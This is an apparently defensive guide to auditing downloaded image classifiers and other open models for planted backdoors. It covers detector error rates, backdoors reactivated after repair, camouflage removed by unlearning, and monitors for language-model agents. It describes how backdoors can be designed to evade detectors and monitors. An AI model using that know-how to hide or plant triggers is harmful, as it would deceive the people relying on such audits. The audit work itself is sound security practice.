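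Microsoft and NVIDIA have since added tests of behaviour. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026), NVIDIA released the Model Risk Bench suite on December 1. The two companies' list of risks is also part of a public index of model safety, in which models are tested on both harmful and legitimate requests. These tests can show whether a modified model has lost its safeguards, but they would probably not expose a backdoor unless a request happened to contain the trigger.

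Legal duties depend on how someone uses the model. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples. The article therefore treats perturbations and tampering as separate threats, but it does not prescribe a test for resistance to either.

Bank supervisors also publish guidance on models, such as SS1/23 in the United Kingdom and SR 26-2 in the United States, both cited in Moody's *One inventory, one lifecycle*. The American guidance does not have the force of law, but it stresses a bank's own responsibility for sound judgment in governing AI models. A bank that follows it would therefore not rely only on its supplier to rule out a hidden "profile-cleaning" mechanism in a loan classifier.

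*Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of open-weight models, partly because nobody can recall a model after its release. Even an honest maker who discovers a backdoor cannot delete the copies people have downloaded, so users have to watch for a warning themselves.

### Tests on the delivered weights

The auditor should load the file on an isolated computer and copy the weights into a format that stores only numbers. The auditor can also load these weights into an independently written version of the stated architecture. This can expose a separate circuit that the supplier added to check digital signatures, because the circuit's weights would not fit. It doesn't rule out a backdoor within the ordinary layers.

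The auditor next tests robustness by running AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on images that the supplier has never seen. The auditor then searches for triggers, using both trigger inversion and AEGIS if the network is adversarially trained, and after that runs the combined test for backdoors like AdvTrojan.

An audit gains more from detectors that examine different evidence than from several similar ones. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), which plants backdoors in AI agents by changing weights directly, explains what common defences examine. Trigger reconstruction does not suit a trigger that depends on context and leads to a sequence of actions. Filters for poisoned examples need the training data, which contains no such examples if the attacker edited the weights instead. Other tools look for unusual statistics in the weights or inputs.

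*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that activation monitors for language models may also fail on a different family of models, or on a backdoor trained to evade a known monitor.

### How much a clean result is worth

Imagine 10,000 downloadable models, of which 100, or 1%, contain a backdoor. Nobody knows the true share, so this figure is only for illustration. Suppose that 80% of the backdoored models and 80% of the clean ones pass a robustness test. A detector then finds 90% of the backdoors but also raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. The table applies each test separately to all 10,000:

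| Result | Backdoored models | Clean models | Chance of a backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| Passes the robustness test | 80 | 7,920 | 1% |
| Detector finds nothing | 10 | 9,405 | 0.11% |
| Detector raises an alarm | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Detector finds nothing, but the attackers can evade it | 95 | 9,405 | 1% |

If backdoored and clean models pass a robustness test equally often, passing it doesn't change the probability that a model has a backdoor. This assumption is realistic for some backdoors. In Soremekun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, backdoors with visible triggers changed robust accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

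A clean result from the detector reduces the chance that the model has a backdoor to about a ninth of what it was. In the last row, the attackers have designed their backdoors so that the detector flags them no more often than clean models, so a clean result is no evidence that the model is safe. If half the backdoors were designed this way, the chance after a clean result would be about 0.56%.

An alarm justifies further tests, such as trying the recovered patch on other networks, but it doesn't justify accusing the supplier, since 85% of the flagged models are clean.

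A second detector with the same error rates would lower the chance that a model that passes has a backdoor from 0.11% to about 0.01%, if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. If both detectors miss the same ten backdoors, the second adds nothing. Two versions of trigger inversion are likely to miss many of the same backdoors.

### How researchers test backdoor defences

In practice, buyers seldom have error rates as reliable as 90% and 5%. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading security and AI conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. Only nine papers reported how stealthy the attacks were, and about 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

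Most of the attacks in these papers used visible triggers and false labels, and none of the five most common attacks was newer than 2021. Around a fifth of the papers used ImageNet, while many more used datasets of small images. Abad and colleagues write in their introduction that over 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but in their conclusion they write that 73% were tested only on those two datasets. The first claim is more plausible because most papers used three datasets.

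They also ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own. On ImageNet, only one defence, Metasift, both stopped the backdoors and kept the network accurate. Attack success fell to 1% or less, and accuracy stayed at roughly 66% to 80%. But Metasift examines the training data before training begins, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it. It also failed on CIFAR-100, where average accuracy was 12.6% even without an attack.

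I-BAU, one of the repairs for trained networks, left accuracy at 39.6% on a CIFAR-100 model with no backdoor, while some other defences kept it near 80%. A buyer who repairs every download as a precaution could therefore make a clean model much less accurate. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that careful tuning might have improved the results.

In a separate test, three detectors found successful BadNets backdoors in several types of network but missed successful backdoors planted with Narcissus, a clean-label attack. A detector's 90% success rate on BadNets may therefore be a poor predictor of its success against a more careful attacker.

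### Repaired models can relearn the backdoor

If a detector raises an alarm, the buyer may try to repair the model and then check that the trigger no longer works. Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, showed that this check is not enough. They planted seven kinds of backdoor in CIFAR-10 networks and applied six repairs. They then searched for a small change to the original trigger that would make it work again, altering each colour value by at most 5% of its range, or about 13 levels.

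| Repair | Original trigger after repair | Altered trigger, white-box | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.18% | 97.62% | 71.64% |
| NAD | 29.04% | 97.16% | 54.04% |
| I-BAU | 6.80% | 84.77% | 60.29% |
| FT-SAM | 4.35% | 95.97% | 75.10% |
| SAU | 2.09% | 91.48% | 43.23% |
| FST | 2.40% | 96.49% | 55.27% |

The figures are average attack success rates. Neural Cleanse did badly even against the original triggers because it left four of the seven backdoors completely intact. The other repairs mostly looked successful until Zhu and colleagues altered the trigger.

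To show that the backdoors were still present after repair, Zhu and colleagues compared the features that a triggered image produces in the backdoored, repaired and clean networks. The repaired networks still resembled the backdoored ones in the units most involved in the backdoor. The resemblance was weaker after I-BAU, SAU and FT-SAM, and they attribute this to the similarity between these repairs and adversarial training.

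However, a search for a small harmful change can also succeed on a network that never had a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on clean networks:

| Network and dataset | White-box, clean → repaired | Queries only, clean → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.00% → 93.92% | 56.98% → 59.93% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.76% → 71.04% | 14.02% → 40.81% |
| ResNet-18, GTSRB | 53.33% → 67.14% | 50.87% → 61.81% |
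| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.80% → 85.15% | 43.60% → 51.04% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, most of the attack's success seems to come from ordinary adversarial weakness rather than a leftover backdoor. The evidence for a leftover backdoor is much stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the repaired networks were far easier to attack than the clean one.

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, used a test that better distinguishes the two explanations. They retrained repaired networks for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. The backdoor returned after every ordinary repair, with the attack's success rate recovering by an average of about 82% and 85% for two of the best methods. Clean networks given the same training did not learn the backdoor, so the repaired ones must have kept something that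 made relearning easy.

The backdoor did stay weak after retraining when Min and colleagues had first fine-tuned the network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. Because a buyer rarely knows the real trigger, they developed a method that uses reconstructed triggers and moves the weights further from their backdoored values, which made the backdoor less likely to return.

Later work has found that backdoors can return after repair in other models too. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested LoRA adapters after a repair had reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero. One training pass over five poisoned examples raised it to 100%, while a harmless adapter and the original base model stayed at 0%. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that 50 poisoned samples were enough to undo older repairs in a model that handles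 pictures and text, though its own method slowed the backdoor's return. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) kept a reactivation attack below 50% success in only half of its tests.

A low attack success rate after repair shows that the known trigger no longer works. To check further, an auditor can briefly retrain the repaired model and a clean comparison model on a few images containing the recovered trigger. If the repaired model learns to respond to the trigger immediately and the clean model does not, the backdoor is probably still there. The auditor should use a copy of the repaired model for this test and delete it afterwards.

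### Changes after the audit

Fine-tuning, merging and compression all produce new weights, so the auditor should repeat the behavioural tests after each. The tests should also be repeated after a developer removes the influence of training data from a model. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) describes an attacker who contributes two sets of correctly labelled images to a training set. One set teaches the trigger, and the other, called camouflage, suppresses it. The attacker then asks the developer to remove the camouflage images' influence from the model, as a person might for privacy reasons, and doing so activates the backdoor. If the developer doesn't test the model again, the only audit it has is of the old weights.

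Because the tests can miss a backdoor, an audit should finally check what the model is allowed to do. Help Net Security reports that the Microsoft and NVIDIA guidance recommends layers of control that companies can update quickly, including input filters, access restrictions, rate limits and human oversight. Rate limits would hinder attackers who rely on many queries (Zhu and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 per image), but not someone who already has a working trigger and needs to use it only once.

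Adding random noise to inputs is less attractive. When Zhu and colleagues tried this against one reactivated backdoor, the noise that cut the backdoor's success rate from 82.97% to 58.17% also cut the network's accuracy from 92.61% to 67.15%.

### A worked example

Suppose a small company downloads a robust ResNet-18 that sorts pictures into CIFAR-10's ten classes of animals and vehicles. The company wants to use it with a camera at a depot to open the gate for trucks. The results below are invented.

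1. The signature is valid, and the company got the key from the maker's own website.
2. The maker names CIFAR-10 and PGD training but gives no hash for the dataset. The company records the training data as unverified.
3. The file is a Pickle. The company opens it on a computer with no network connection, extracts the weights, and loads them into its own copy of ResNet-18. They fit.
4. The maker advertises 52% robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. On 1,000 of the company's own pictures, the result is 49%. The margin of error for a sample of this size is about three points, so the claim is plausible.
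5. Trigger inversion finds a 5×5 patch that turns 81% of pictures into "truck", with an anomaly index of 2.6. The patch also works between 70% and 77% of the time on three robust networks from other makers. It is probably a natural weakness and not a planted one. AEGIS finds no extra cluster in any class.
6. The worst patch in the combined test lowers robust accuracy from 49% to 38%. The other three networks lose similar amounts. A backdoor like AdvTrojan should have brought it close to zero.
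7. The weights contain no unusual outliers compared with those of the other networks.
8. The company fine-tunes the model on its own pictures, and robust accuracy falls to 35%. It repeats the fine-tuning with adversarial training, which restores the figure to 48%, and runs the trigger searches again. They find only the patch from step 5.
9. The "truck" patch would open the gate for anyone who displayed it, whether or not somebody planted it. The company therefore also requires a registered number plate.

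The company could then record the remaining risk like this:

> The model file matches the one its maker signed. After fine-tuning, the model classifies 48% of test pictures correctly under AutoAttack at an L∞ budget of 8/255. One small patch makes the model classify most pictures as trucks, a weakness other networks share. The tests showed no sign of a planted backdoor, but they could have missed one with a faint, clean-label or cryptographic trigger, and nobody has verified the training data. The model may be used on its own to count vehicles, but not to open the gate.

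The statement gives no overall probability of a backdoor, because the company has no reliable figure for how common backdoors are or how often its tests miss them.

### What a small user can afford

Checking a signature and converting a file take minutes. Limiting the deployed model may also take little effort, and it works against backdoors that no detector can find. A user with few resources should take these steps first, then run AutoAttack on a sample of their own pictures.

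Searching for triggers can take much more computing time and memory. The successful experiments by Abad and colleagues took over 170 days of computing time in total, even without two of the slower detectors. Several defences did not finish within ten hours, and some runs failed after using more than 300 gigabytes of memory. Trigger inversion also takes far more computation on a network with 1,000 classes than on one with ten.

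For a small classifier, training a new one may take less time than a thorough audit. Pan's PGD training on CIFAR-10 took about two hours, though Soremekun and colleagues needed about 25 hours on average for their robust networks. Retraining removes the risk of a dishonest supplier but not the risk of poisoned data, so the user should get the dataset from its original source and check its hash. Retraining makes little sense for a large language model, which few users could afford to train.

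A buyer should choose another supplier if the signature fails, if the robustness score is far below the advertised one, or if a small patch works on this model but not on similar ones. If the model will control something valuable, a supplier's refusal to name the training data is also a good reason to switch. In the example of 10,000 models, switching to a supplier whose models have a 0.1% chance of containing a backdoor lowers the risk about as much as a clean result from the detector. Unlike the benefit of a clean result, this reduction doesn't disappear when an attacker learns how the detector works.
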